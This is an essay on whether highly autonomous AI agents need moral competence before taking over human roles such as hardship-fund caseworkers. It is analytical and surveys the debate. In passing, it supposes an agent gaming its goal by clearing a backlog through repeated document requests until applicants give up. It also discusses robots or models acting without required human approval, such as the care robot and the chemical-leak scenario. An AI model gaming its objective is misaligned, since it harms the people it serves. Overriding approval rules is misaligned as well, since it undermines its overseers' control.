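# Whether highly autonomous machines need moral competence before they take over human roles

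## The question and the terms it depends on

Machine ethics is the branch of ethics that studies how machines ought to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* separates it from the study of how people ought to use machines. The subject was largely theoretical while machines did narrow jobs under close direction, but it has become practical now that organisations are considering software for whole roles. A role is a recognised position, such as nurse, driver or caseworker, whose holder owes duties to particular people. Whoever fills a role makes moral decisions along with technical ones, often without thinking of them as moral. For example, a nurse with two patients ringing at once decides who waits. A machine that takes over the role takes over those decisions too. Some philosophers and engineers conclude that the machine must be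 morally competent before it takes over the role. Others doubt this, or doubt that "morally competent" has a clear meaning when applied to a machine.

### The hardship fund

In an invented case, a city council runs a fund that makes one-off emergency hardship payments to people who cannot buy food, heat their homes or replace a broken cooker. Twelve caseworkers decide the applications under written rules. Applicants must live in the city, have savings below a fixed limit, and supply three months of statements for every bank account in their name. Nobody may receive two payments within twelve months unless the circumstances are exceptional.

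The council proposes to replace the caseworkers with an AI agent, which is a language model (a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) connected to tools that let it take actions. The agent would read each application, ask for missing documents, check the council's records, pay or refuse, and write to the applicant. No person would approve the individual decisions.

Most applications are routine, but some are not. A father applies in January because his boiler has failed and there is a baby in the house. He already had a payment in August, which he spent on his mother's funeral. The rules permit a second payment in exceptional circumstances but do not define the phrase. A woman who left a violent husband last week has every document except the statements for their joint account. If she asks the bank for copies, it will post them to the address where he still lives.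 Her application is incomplete under a literal reading of the evidence rule, but whoever handles it has to see that the usual request for a missing document would be dangerous in her case. Another man's savings are plainly over the limit, so refusal is correct, but he has written in the comments box that none of it will matter after the weekend. The payment rules do not cover such a comment, but an experienced caseworker would telephone him.

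Better drafting would remove some of these difficulties, but Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) doubt that it could remove them all. In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, they argue that most important norms are so vague and context-dependent that they are of little use unless whoever applies them can reason about how they apply.

An obvious fix is a rule that sends hard cases to a person. *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, by the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, describes a care robot with such a rule, which must consult a remote supervisor before it gives any medication. A patient in severe pain asks for a painkiller that would be harmless, but the connection is down and the robot can't reach the supervisor despite repeated calls. It must either break the rule or leave the patient in needless pain. The hardship agent would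 be in a similar position on a Friday evening with nobody on duty. It would also have to recognise that a case was hard before the rule could help.

### The competence requirement

The competence requirement is the claim that a highly autonomous machine may take over a human role only if it has adequate moral competence for that role. "May" refers to moral rather than legal permission, and "only if" makes competence a necessary condition. If the requirement is true and the agent lacks adequate competence for deciding hardship payments, the council does wrong by putting it in charge of them, even if it is faster and cheaper than the caseworkers.

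The requirement leaves open whether moral competence is sufficient as well as necessary. Adequate eyesight is necessary for a driving licence, but nobody gets a licence for eyesight alone. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2007) gives the example of a robot that might be competent to decide what a person should eat next, though she could still justifiably want to decide for herself. Similarly, the council might have reason not to use even a fully competent agent, perhaps because of its obligations to the twelve people who would lose their jobs.

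The requirement restricts only the deployment of a machine in a role, so people remain free to build such a machine or study it. Researchers could develop the hardship agent, run it on applications that the caseworkers closed years ago and publish the results without breaching the requirement, because no applicant's rent or food would depend on the output. The requirement also ties moral competence to a particular role, since an agent with enough of it for hardship payments might have far too little for child protection.

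### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Machine autonomy is the degree to which a machine chooses and carries out actions without a human directing or approving each one. Benefit systems already vary in how autonomous they are.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a tool that matches the medical condition on a claim to the closest entry in a central list. An official then reviews the case and makes the final decision, according to The Independent's *DWP reveals how it is using AI to make decisions on benefits*. The department is also testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, a means-tested benefit, that may need review. Staff still decide every case the model selects, the department told IBTimes UK (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*), but the model now influences whose claims they look at. A New Zealand bill of May 2026 would permit much more automation.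 The Green Party, which opposes the bill, says in *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people’s survival* (2026) that it would allow automated decisions on any benefit matter. The party objects that a computer cannot weigh what a family needs to put food on the table that week.

The hardship agent is at the high end of this range because it would handle an application from first reading to payment. The council could move it lower by, for example, requiring a caseworker's signature on every refusal or on any payment above a certain sum.

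High autonomy of this sort is no longer hypothetical, because AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Flood warning*, a 2026 opinion piece in Computer Weekly, the writer asked an agent whether the tax band on a house was fair. The agent compared the neighbours' bands and proposed further steps. The writer stopped it there, expecting that it would otherwise have gathered property records, drafted an appeal and submitted it unaided.

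Philosophers also use "autonomy" in another sense. For the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, an autonomous being binds itself to principles it can recognise as valid, and does not merely follow its desires or someone else's orders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophy uses a strong notion of autonomy as the basis for responsibility and personhood, while the technical notion used in robotics is relative to human control and comes in degrees. Either kind can exist without the other. A junior caseworker who needs a manager's signature for every payment has almost no technical autonomy but, as a reasoning adult, is fully autonomous in Kant's sense. A machine could make payments unsupervised for a month without having any Kantian autonomy. The competence requirement concerns technical autonomy, so a reader can accept or reject it without deciding whether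 any machine could be autonomous in Kant's sense.

### Performance, competence and agency

Suppose the agent grants the father his second payment. This is good moral performance, meaning a morally acceptable output or action, whatever produced it. Perhaps past caseworkers happened to approve most applications that contained the word "boiler", and the agent's training reproduced the pattern. In that case, the agent would have refused him if he had written "heating" instead.

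Moral competence is the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation and to judge and act on it reliably. A competent agent's decision would depend on the cold house and the baby. It would stay the same if the father gave the same facts in different words, but it might change if the baby were staying with grandparents until the repair.

Moral agency is more than either, because a moral agent can have duties and bear responsibility. A caseworker who refuses the father out of spite has wronged him. The council can discipline her, he can resent what she did, and she owes him an apology. A machine might match her best decisions for years without being able to owe anyone an apology.

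The contrast between performance and competence comes from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language from their use of it on a given occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Haas and colleagues applied it to the moral evaluation of language models. We often explain people's good performance by an underlying competence, but that inference is unsafe for language models because a good answer may only reproduce patterns in the training text. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Haas, told the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, that it is possible to "perform well but not understand" and that competence requires outputs based on morally relevant considerations.

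Writers define moral competence differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) defines it in terms of reliable behaviour and rejects the idea that a system must have genuine moral understanding before it is deployed. Freire and colleagues point out that some people reserve the term for beings capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current language models do not qualify under that definition. But if the definition includes responsibility, competence becomes nearly the same as agency, and requiring competence would bar machines from these roles almost by definition.

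Philosophers call a machine's own capacity to suffer harm its moral status or patiency. That is a separate question, because the requirement is meant to protect the applicants.

### Moor's four levels

An artificial moral agent is a machine built to take moral considerations into account in its decisions. The term does not imply full moral agency. Many authors borrow "agent" from software engineering, where it implies no rights or responsibilities. Moor's classification, first published in 2006, is the usual way to identify what kind of ethical agent a machine is.

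The lowest level is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey, whose use in Qatar reduced the demand for enslaved boys as riders. The British model that selects benefit claims for review belongs at least at this level. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, found that only 21 per cent of these reviews identify a payment error, so the selection affects who goes through an intrusive check that finds no error.

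An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually safety or security, built into its design. For example, a cash machine checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals. Payment software at the hardship fund would also be an implicit ethical agent if it blocked any duplicate payment, even with no information about why a duplicate matters.

Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations, and can work out what to do when principles conflict. Moor imagined a machine that distributes aid after a disaster such as Hurricane Katrina. It would track supplies and decide whom to help first, perhaps more fairly than officials did after Katrina. In 2007 Moor still called such machines futuristic, but recommended them as the field's goal.

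Full ethical agents also make and justify ethical judgements, and they have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of thoughts to be about things). The standard example is a normal adult, such as one of the fund's caseworkers.

In Moor's classification, current AI agents are certainly ethical impact agents. Those with built-in refusals or spending limits are also implicit ethical agents, since Moor allows one machine to be of several types. Nobody has shown that AI agents are conscious or have free will, so there is no good reason to call them full ethical agents. The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is harder to draw, and Moor thought it might sometimes be a matter of degree.

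Some evidence puts leading language models above people at identifying moral considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compared checklists, written by people and by leading models, of the considerations that a good analysis of a case should cover. The models' checklists captured 83 to 89 per cent of the considerations in the human ones, and contained at least 2.26 times as many distinct relevant considerations. This suggests that models can spot morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations. The evidence that they can weigh those considerations and act on the result is much less favourable. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) placed nine leading models in three simulated jobs. In one, the model monitors an industrial site and must choose whether to stop a chemical leak without the manager's approval. Rewording a scenario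 without altering any morally relevant fact changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points.

How much this counts against explicit agency depends on what explicit agency requires. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues object that applying Moor's distinction requires inspecting a machine's internal logic, which is often too opaque, and they propose a test that an outside observer can use. The test has two conditions. First, some theory of which actions are ethical must predict the machine's behaviour better than any rival theory does. Second, it must be impossible to guarantee that the machine will always choose those actions. Current agents easily meet the second condition, but an agent whose choices follow the phrasing of an application more closely than the facts in it fails the first. Libert and colleagues also found that a model's success in one scenario did not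 predict its competence in another. It is therefore fairest to place current agents on the boundary of explicit agency, with the same model above it in some tasks and below it in others.

### What the council has to decide

The council's choice depends on several questions, and their order matters because an early answer can change a later one. For example, if supervised agents need no moral competence of their own, a council that keeps supervisors can spend less on testing.

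1. Does the agent's autonomy make moral competence necessary, or would a good record of decisions be enough without it?
2. What are applicants entitled to expect of whoever decides their applications, and does a machine in the role change that?
3. What would count as moral competence in a machine?
4. How much of it does this role demand, given what a wrong refusal can do to someone with no money for food?
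5. How could the council test for it before any applicant depends on the result?
6. Could human supervision make up for competence that the agent lacks, and would it prevent a responsibility gap, in which the agent causes harm and no person can fairly answer for it?
7. If the agent is competent enough, what else must the council do first, such as compensating the twelve caseworkers?

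## Does greater autonomy make moral competence necessary?

The main argument for the competence requirement starts from the fact that somebody has to make the moral decisions in a role. When a highly autonomous machine takes over, no person is left to make them. In full, the argument has six steps:

1. The role contains morally charged situations, in which an action or a failure to act can harm or wrong somebody.
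2. The designers cannot foresee all of these situations and settle in advance what the machine should do in each.
3. No human will settle them as they arise.
4. The machine will therefore settle them itself, whether or not anyone built it to do so.
5. Whoever settles such situations in a role should do so competently.
6. The machine should therefore be morally competent for the role before it takes over.

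The argument depends mostly on the premise that no human will settle these situations, because that is the only premise that involves autonomy. The hardship fund's caseworkers already use a database that has no moral competence and needs none, because a caseworker looks at its results before anyone is refused. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) makes the more general point that people can make up for a tool's lack of moral competence, but an agent pursues its goals without direct supervision, and nobody may be able to step in at the critical moment.

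Developers are making more and more machines highly autonomous. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift towards agents that work with little human intervention, and gives an early example of what can happen. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare. The airline argued that it was not bound by the offer, so it had presumably not meant to let a chatbot decide what it owed grieving customers, but a tribunal held it to the offer.

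The premise about foresight explains why a good record of decisions is not enough. If designers could list every application, the council could check the agent's answer to each one, and it would not matter how the agent reached it. But new kinds of application keep arriving, and a good record is evidence only about applications that resemble the old ones. An agent that went by the word "boiler" could have such a record. The council needs some reason to expect good decisions in untested cases, and moral competence would provide one.

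The claim that whoever settles such situations should do so competently depends partly on what people can reasonably expect of anyone in a role. Few would deny that a human caseworker should settle them competently.

### From Picard to Scheutz

Rosalind Picard, a computer scientist at MIT, gave an early version of the argument in *Affective Computing* (1997), a book about machines that recognise and respond to emotion. She remarked that the greater a machine's freedom, the more it will need moral standards. Taken literally, this is too general, because a program that plays the board game Go against itself has a great deal of freedom but doesn't need moral standards. It is more plausible if "freedom" means freedom to affect people in ways that nobody has checked.

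In *Moral Machines* (2009), the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen treat autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations as two separate dimensions. An autopilot has a lot of autonomy and very little moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas has some sensitivity but no power to act. They call a machine's morality "operational" when its designers and users fully control the values in it, and "functional" when the machine can assess moral problems itself. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) reads the book as hinting that a machine's capacity for autonomous action limits how ethically sensitive it can be, which would not show that autonomous machines need such sensitivity. Allen, Wallach and Iva Smit came closer to claiming a need in a 2006 article. They wrote that "ethical subroutines" become more important as machines operate autonomously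 in more environments, which is still a weaker claim than that they are necessary.

Scheutz makes the stronger claim that any ordinary situation can turn into a moral dilemma for an autonomous robot, because it will keep encountering people, objects and events that its designers did not anticipate. Letting the robot learn does not help, since it leaves the designers with even less control. In one of his smaller examples, a cat jumps on a stationary robot vacuum cleaner, which starts up, and the frightened cat sprains its ankle getting off. In another, a warehouse robot stops suddenly to avoid a collision, and a worker dashing past runs into it. Scheutz considers a ban on autonomous robots unrealistic and sees moral competence as the only other way to minimise such harm.

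His care robot, the one that cannot reach its supervisor while a patient is in pain, is a better test of the claim than the cat. Scheutz describes a series of fixes that a programmer might try on any robot, and they are easiest to follow in this case. Let S be the situation in which the patient asks for a painkiller, and let A be the action of handing it over. The robot starts with the rule "in S, do A". It may not do A without approval, so the programmer adds a list of impermissible actions, Imp, and changes the rule to "in S, do A only if A is not in Imp". Now the robot stands still. But it also has a duty to keep the patient's pain as low as possible, so standing still is wrong too, and the programmer adds that to the list. The next version lets the robot choose the best of whatever remains:

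Perm(S) = {A : A is available in S, and A is not in Imp}

If the robot can only hand over the drug or wait, Perm(S) is empty. The rule then gives no result, so the robot does nothing, even though doing nothing is listed as impermissible.

The programmer might then tell the robot to choose the action with the highest utility (a numerical score for how good an action is) whenever every option is impermissible. But a score based on things like energy use does not reflect how serious each wrong is, so the programmer has to add moral costs to it. Scheutz shows the difficulty with a robot that finds a badly wounded person. If carrying the person takes little energy, the robot takes them straight to the hospital. If it takes more, the robot only calls for help and waits, even though the moral costs are the same. To prevent this, the programmer would have to adjust the weight of energy against a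 life for each situation, which the moral costs were already supposed to do.

A human carer would consider how severe the pain is and whether she could later justify breaking the order. Scheutz concludes that a robot needs explicit representations of duties and values, and the ability to reason with them. His example supports a weaker conclusion, that lists and fixed weights can fail to settle what to do. A language model might handle the case sensibly even though nobody has written down its duties.

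A simpler objection is that one more rule would solve the problem, such as a rule that the robot may give a harmless painkiller after three failed calls. Once someone describes a case, it is no longer unforeseen, so no single example can prove that designers will always miss something. Better evidence would be that new kinds of case keep turning up after designers have dealt with the old ones.

### The objection that safe machines are enough

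Van Wynsberghe and Robbins offer the most detailed criticism of such arguments in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They reject all the reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, and call for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Formosa and Ryan reply to each point in *Making Moral Machines*.

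Both pairs of authors reserve the term "artificial moral agent" for machines that do more than behave safely. Byford, Fossa and colleagues (2019), machine ethicists who also answered the critique, include machines that avoid unethical consequences simply because of their design. This broader definition leaves the critics little to oppose, because they also want safe machines.

The critics' main argument is that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. They think Scheutz's test, whether an action or omission could harm someone, is far too broad. Industrial robots have killed people, and if the misuse of personal data counts as harm, an internet-connected fridge can cause it too, but nobody thinks a fridge should reason about ethics. A therapy dog in a care home could hurt a resident, but its trainers only try to make it safe and reliable. Corti, a program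 that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only informs the operator, who decides what to do.

Formosa and Ryan accept this for simple appliances and for Corti, but deny that it holds for every machine. Their main counterexample is a self-driving car in an emergency, which must brake or swerve before any human could take over. This reply succeeds. The critics' distinction is also sound, and it is consistent with the competence requirement, which applies only to machines that take over human roles. The hardship agent would have the caseworkers' power to pay or refuse, which neither Corti nor the dog has. The distinction does count against Scheutz's version, because the mere possibility of a dilemma does not show that a machine needs moral competence.

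The critics have the stronger argument about inevitability. They see no reason to believe that machines must take on moral roles. Formosa and Ryan concede that inevitability is not itself a reason for anything, but maintain that keeping a human in the loop is impossible in cases like emergency braking. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, call this a "false inevitability". The car has to handle the emergency without a human only because people released it onto the road, and the law could have forbidden that.

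Sison and Redín also pointed out that Uber and Lyft had sold their stakes in autonomous vehicles, and that forecasts had put the transformation 30 years away. This evidence is now dated, since *Artificial Moral Agents*, a 2025 review by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, already cites Waymo's cars as making real-time decisions in traffic. But the same review criticises talk of inevitability for overlooking regulation and public resistance, and the cars are on the road because companies and regulators chose to put them there. The argument from autonomy does not depend on inevitability, because it concerns only what follows if the council removes the caseworkers and leaves open whether the council should remove them.

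Critics propose ordinary safety engineering instead of moral machines. A lift door has a sensor so that it doesn't close on people, a lawnmower has a guard over its blades, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. If the aim is to prevent harm, they argue, designers should build safe robots and call them safe, because the word "moral" encourages people to believe a robot cares about them.

Formosa and Ryan answer that safety is not enough in three kinds of case:

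- The machine could allow harm by doing nothing, as when someone falls into a river beside it.
- The safety of one person competes with that of another, as it does for a robotic triage nurse with too little medicine to go round.
- Safety conflicts with another value, as when a patient refuses medication.

They add that a machine needs moral judgement in these cases only if handing the decision to a human is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable. Sison and Redín respond that a separate rescue robot could handle the river case, and that the other cases arise only if people choose to take themselves out of the decision.

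The river is a weak example, because an engineer can give a robot a rescue function much as she gives a lift a sensor. The cases of competing claims are stronger. Safety engineers often rely on a safe state that a machine can return to. The lift, for example, stops with its doors open, and the mower cuts its motor. The hardship agent has no safe state. If it refuses an application, a family may go without heating. If it pays, it uses money that later applicants may need, and if it waits, somebody with no food goes hungry. Formosa and Ryan's reply therefore succeeds for the council's agent, as long as the council actually leaves the decisions to it.

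Another proposal is to restrict where a machine operates. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, could not predict its next move, but this caused no moral problem because it could only play Go. In later work Robbins called this approach "envelopment" and compared it to a dishwasher, which avoids the hazards of a dishwashing robot by keeping the job inside a box. Formosa and Ryan reply that the equivalent of that box for a self-driving car would be a zone without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. People outside the zone would still depend on human drivers, whom Formosa and Ryan expect to be more dangerous than self-driving cars. A breakdown or a stray animal could also cause an emergency inside the zone.

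That is a good answer where a machine is useful only in an open setting, but it does not show that envelopment fails everywhere. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* also discusses AlphaGo, but as a warning that an agent may reach its goal by a method that surprises people, because they rarely specify how it should get there. AlphaGo's surprise was a brilliant move in Go, but an agent told to clear the hardship fund's backlog might discover that it can do so by repeatedly requesting documents until applicants give up.

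The other reasons in the exchange may be good ones for building and studying machines with moral competence, but they do not show that a machine in a human role must have it. Some machine ethicists hope that moral reasoning will make the public trust machines, but Formosa and Ryan concede that it could also reduce trust, since a machine that uses its own judgement is harder to predict. Others expect machines to become better moral reasoners than people, or expect to learn something about ethics by trying to build them.

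In one example from this debate, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car has a breathalyser and will not start. The critics use the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misuse of a machine. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car unable to take her danger into account is hardly an improvement. They are right, because the case is just as hard for a simple device, which stops the car whatever danger she is in. The hardship agent would also fail to take account of the applicant's situation if it insisted on the missing bank statements from a woman who has left her husband. It doesn't follow that a more sophisticated machine would judge either case well.

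The two sides disagree less about deployment than they appear to. The critics would keep machines out of moral roles, and the competence requirement would keep out any machine that lacks moral competence. That may currently exclude many machines, since none of the models that Libert and colleagues tested followed a coherent moral policy across all three simulated jobs. The argument from autonomy would give a council that could find no competent agent a reason to keep its caseworkers.

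### An Aristotelian assessment

Sison and Redín complain that neither side has a theory of what a moral agent is, so they take one from Aristotle. For Aristotle, an action is voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent knows the particulars of what he is doing. It is good only if the act, the intention and the circumstances are all right. A politician who gives to the poor to be photographed does the right thing with the wrong intention. Sison and Redín argue that a machine has no will and cannot choose its own ends, because its designers set the goal and it works out only the means. They conclude that it never acts voluntarily and so cannot be a moral agent, however well it behaves.

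They also use Aristotle's distinction between *praxis* (action) and *poiesis* (production). A chair is good if it meets the standard for chairs, whether a person or a machine made it. A generous act is different, because part of its value lies in the generosity of the person who performs it. On this view, machines only produce things, so people should judge them as instruments and keep moral praise and blame for whoever designs or uses them. For example, if a man ignores the instructions, sits in the back of a self-driving car on a busy highway and crashes, he is responsible because he voluntarily did what led to the crash, even though he did not want it to happen.

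This is a good reason not to call machines moral agents. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without Aristotle, arguing that only humans should count as moral agents because the purpose of holding someone responsible is to maintain or improve society. The hardship agent could not take the blame for a cruel refusal on either account. But the competence requirement concerns how well the machine decides, and people can demand good decisions from an instrument without regarding it as responsible.

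Sison and Redín's view may lead to something stricter than the competence requirement. They hold that people need practical wisdom to judge intentions and circumstances, and that machines cannot have it because they cannot operate outside the rules they are given. If deciding what counts as "exceptional circumstances" requires practical wisdom, then on their view no machine should decide it. The claim about rules is the weak point. A language model runs on an algorithm, but it can give a sensible answer about the father's second application even though nobody wrote a rule into it about funerals and broken boilers. Running on an algorithm therefore doesn't rule out good judgement, although a sensible answer doesn't prove that the model has practical wisdom.

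### Autonomy in Hooker's sense

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) seems to argue that autonomy guarantees ethical behaviour, and he later published a version of the argument with Tae Wan Kim. If autonomy did guarantee this, moral competence would not be a separate concern.

Hooker starts from the difference between action and mere behaviour. When a mosquito bites someone, only chemistry and biology explain it. When a person holds her breath to stop hiccups, physical causes and her reasons both explain it. Behaviour that can be explained in both ways is action, and a being capable of action is an agent. A machine could therefore be an agent. Hooker imagines a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed and, when asked, explains that its joints are rusting and its mechanic has told it to avoid water. Even if its owner could predict everything it does from its code,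 the owner could still reasonably treat it as an agent.

Hooker's generalisation principle requires that a person's reasons for an action be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. Suppose someone lies just because it is convenient. If everyone did this, nobody would believe the lies, and lying would no longer serve its purpose. The liar's reasons are therefore inconsistent, so they cannot explain the behaviour, and the lie is not really an action. Hooker concludes that all genuine actions are ethical, and therefore that an autonomous machine, meaning one that acts on coherent reasons, is an ethical machine.

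The conclusion follows only because Hooker has changed the meaning of "autonomous". In the technical sense, the hardship agent becomes autonomous as soon as nobody has to approve its payments, but removing the approval does not make its reasons coherent. An engineer would call the agent that looks for the word "boiler" highly autonomous, while Hooker would say it isn't autonomous at all. The council would have to find out whether the agent acts ethically before calling it autonomous in Hooker's sense.

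Once the two senses of autonomy are distinguished, the original worry returns. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that systems with practical agency but no moral autonomy are a greater risk, because they are less likely to arrive at moral behaviour on their own. The hardship agent might be such a system.

Even autonomy in Hooker's sense might not be enough for the council. An agent's reasons can be coherent even if it has overlooked a fact that should be among them. For example, an agent that asks every applicant for missing statements, because the fund needs evidence, has a coherent policy even if it overlooks the danger to the woman who has left her husband. Moral competence includes noticing what matters, and a test of coherence does not ensure that an agent can do this.

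### Necessary but not sufficient

None of these authors defends both the competence requirement and the claim that competence is not enough. Formosa and Ryan come close, because they argue that some machines need moral judgement but that a machine with it could still be unsuitable for a particular job. For instance, they say that people might lose moral skills they no longer practise if machines do care work, and they leave open an outright ban on military robots that decide to kill. But they offer these points as reasons for caution about particular uses, not as a general list of conditions.

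*Black Box Deployed* comes closest to setting a threshold for deployment. Because language models lack principled deliberation and moral motives, the paper requires instead that a system be able to serve as a "causal proxy" for human moral action, roughly by bringing about what a person acting morally would have brought about. It also requires adequate safeguards for reliability, public trust and corrigibility (people's ability to correct the system).

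*Black Box Deployed*, however, counts corrigibility as part of moral competence, which blurs the line between competence and other conditions for deployment. By its definition, an agent that decides every hardship application well is not morally competent if nobody can correct it or switch it off. It seems more accurate to call the agent competent and still refuse to deploy it. The argument from autonomy allows this, because it concerns only how well the machine decides the cases in front of it.

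### How to tell whether a role meets the premises

Scheutz and Thomas Arnold, quoted in *Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018), suggest confining a robot's moral competence to its particular role, since robots will have specific jobs long before they are general members of society. An assessment of what competence a role requires should therefore start with what the person in it does in an ordinary month. The job title is a poor guide, because most jobs mix routine tasks with difficult ones.

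Formosa and Ryan's three kinds of case make a useful checklist for morally charged situations, and the hardship fund involves all three. The man who wrote that none of it will matter after the weekend may die if the agent does nothing. Applicants compete for the same money, and the demand for evidence conflicts with the safety of the woman who has left her husband. A program that only checked whether an address was inside the city would face almost none of these problems. Its mistakes could still be harmful, but they would be factual errors that better data would fix.

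The council can use old files to find out how far designers can settle cases in advance. It could write rules that give the right answer to every application from one year, then apply them to the next year's. If the rules almost never go wrong, a rule-following program may be enough. If caseworkers repeatedly had to decide differently from the rules, and for a different reason each time, designers will not be able to settle every case in advance. The council should also look at how serious the errors are, since a rule that fails once in a thousand applications could fail in a case where someone's life is in danger.

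It also helps to ask whether anyone can state the limits of what the machine will receive. Nobody can in this case, because people can write anything in the application form's comments box. Removing the box would make the agent more predictable, but the man would be in just as much danger and the council wouldn't know.

To test the premise that no human will settle the morally charged cases, the council needs to identify who would see each one before the decision takes effect, and whether that person would have the time, information and authority to change it. The premise is false of Corti, because the operator hears the call herself. It is true of a self-driving car in an emergency, when no human has time to intervene. The premise still holds if a person sees only the cases the machine refers to her, because the machine has already made a moral judgement in choosing which to refer. Hardship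 decisions take hours or days, so the council could put a caseworker back into the process or restrict the agent's duties.

Under the council's present proposal, though, all three premises hold for the role. The files contain morally charged cases. The rules mention exceptional circumstances without defining them, and the drafters could hardly have listed them all. Nobody will read the agent's decision before it goes to the applicant.

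## What people may expect of whoever fills the role

The argument from autonomy assumes that whoever decides the morally charged cases in a role should decide them competently. Applicants have a right to expect this of a human caseworker. It is less clear that they have a right to expect anything of a machine, or that a right they hold against a caseworker could continue after she no longer has the job.

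### Predicting and demanding

"Expect" has two meanings. An applicant may expect a reply within three days because replies have always taken three days. This expectation is predictive, and if the reply takes a week, she has only made a wrong prediction. She may also expect the caseworker to read her application. If he throws it away unread, she has a complaint against him, even if he does this so often that she predicted it. Her expectation was legitimate, meaning that she was entitled to it and that he wronged her by disappointing it without justification.

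In *Freedom and Resentment*, the philosopher P. F. Strawson (1962) explained such demands through the emotions that go with them. If a man treads on a woman's hand while trying to help her, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but she won't resent it in the same way. Strawson argued that resentment, gratitude and similar "reactive attitudes" rest on an "expectation of, and demand for" some degree of goodwill. Making this demand means being prone to these attitudes when somebody ignores it. People also make the demand on behalf of others, as when a neighbour is indignant about how the council treated an applicant.

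Wallace (1994) developed this idea in *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments*. On his account, to hold someone responsible is to be subject to resentment, indignation or guilt in dealing with that person, and the main question is when it is fair to do so. He uses "moral expectation" interchangeably with "moral obligation" and "moral demand", according to *Taking Demands Out of Blame*, so he does not mean a prediction. He also separates feeling a reactive emotion from being right to feel it, according to *Feeling Good*, a review of the book in First Things. People may resent an action that does not deserve it, or fail to resent one that does. Applicants' feelings about the hardship agent therefore cannot settle what they may demand of it.

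### What a role adds

People demand some goodwill in every relationship, but Strawson observed that its form varies with the relationship. A role can make the demand quite specific. Suppose a man asks his neighbour for £200 and the neighbour stops listening halfway through. The neighbour is rude, but he had no duty to consider the request. If the man applies to a council fund and the caseworker stops reading halfway through his application, she does him a more serious wrong. The council told people how to apply and employed her to consider what they send. The man gave her three months of bank statements because he expected her to consider them, and he may have nobody else to ask.

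Someone applying for a means-tested benefit may not be entitled to the money, since his savings may be over the limit, but he is entitled to a fair hearing. The caseworker should consider all the relevant information he has supplied and ignore irrelevant details, such as his surname. She should let him answer any evidence against him before she refuses him, and tell him her reasons. None of this depends on who she is, so if she falls ill and a temporary worker takes over her files, the applicants are entitled to the same hearing from him.

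The argument from legitimate expectations extends this reasoning from a temporary worker to a machine:

1. People may expect moral conduct from whoever decides the morally charged cases in a role.
2. An autonomous machine now decides them.
3. People may therefore expect the same conduct after the machine takes over.
4. In cases that nobody foresaw, a decider's conduct will be reliably moral only if the decider is morally competent.
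5. The machine should therefore be morally competent before it takes over.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies by several machine ethicists to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. In his reply, the philosopher Fabio Fossa briefly argues that if a task calls for moral agency when people do it, anyone who hands it to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role, even without choosing to. He concludes that the machine should meet people's moral expectations of that role.

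### Does the expectation outlast the caseworker?

The premise about "whoever decides" is too broad. Some schools let a lottery decide who gets a place when too many children apply, but parents expect moral conduct only from the people who run the lottery. A lottery is acceptable there because no child in the draw has a better claim than the others, so each is entitled only to an equal chance. Hardship applicants are entitled to more, because the fund's rules make exceptional circumstances a reason for paying. The premise therefore holds for roles in which people are entitled to have their circumstances considered.

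Strawson's account seems to raise a bigger difficulty, because the demand he describes is for goodwill, and there is no good evidence that current machines have any. But applicants expect a caseworker both to care whether they can eat and to deal with their applications properly, and she can meet one expectation without meeting the other. A caseworker who privately despised applicants but read every file with care would fail them only in goodwill. The competence requirement assumes only that the expectation of proper treatment also applies to a machine. If applicants are also entitled to goodwill from whoever decides, the council has a reason to keep its caseworkers however competent the agent is.

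Some philosophers would deny that a machine decides anything. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, describe Deborah Johnson as a main proponent of this view. Johnson holds that an action must come from internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, that give the agent a reason for it. In her view, machines lack these states, so their behavior doesn't count as action.

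If Johnson is right, either the council decided the applications in advance, when it installed the agent, or nobody decided them. The council can't have decided the case of the woman who left her violent husband, because nobody there had imagined a bank posting statements to his address. If nobody decided it, the council owed her a decision and never gave her one, so her complaint is at least as strong as before. The argument therefore requires only that a machine "decides" a case in the sense that its output settles what happens.

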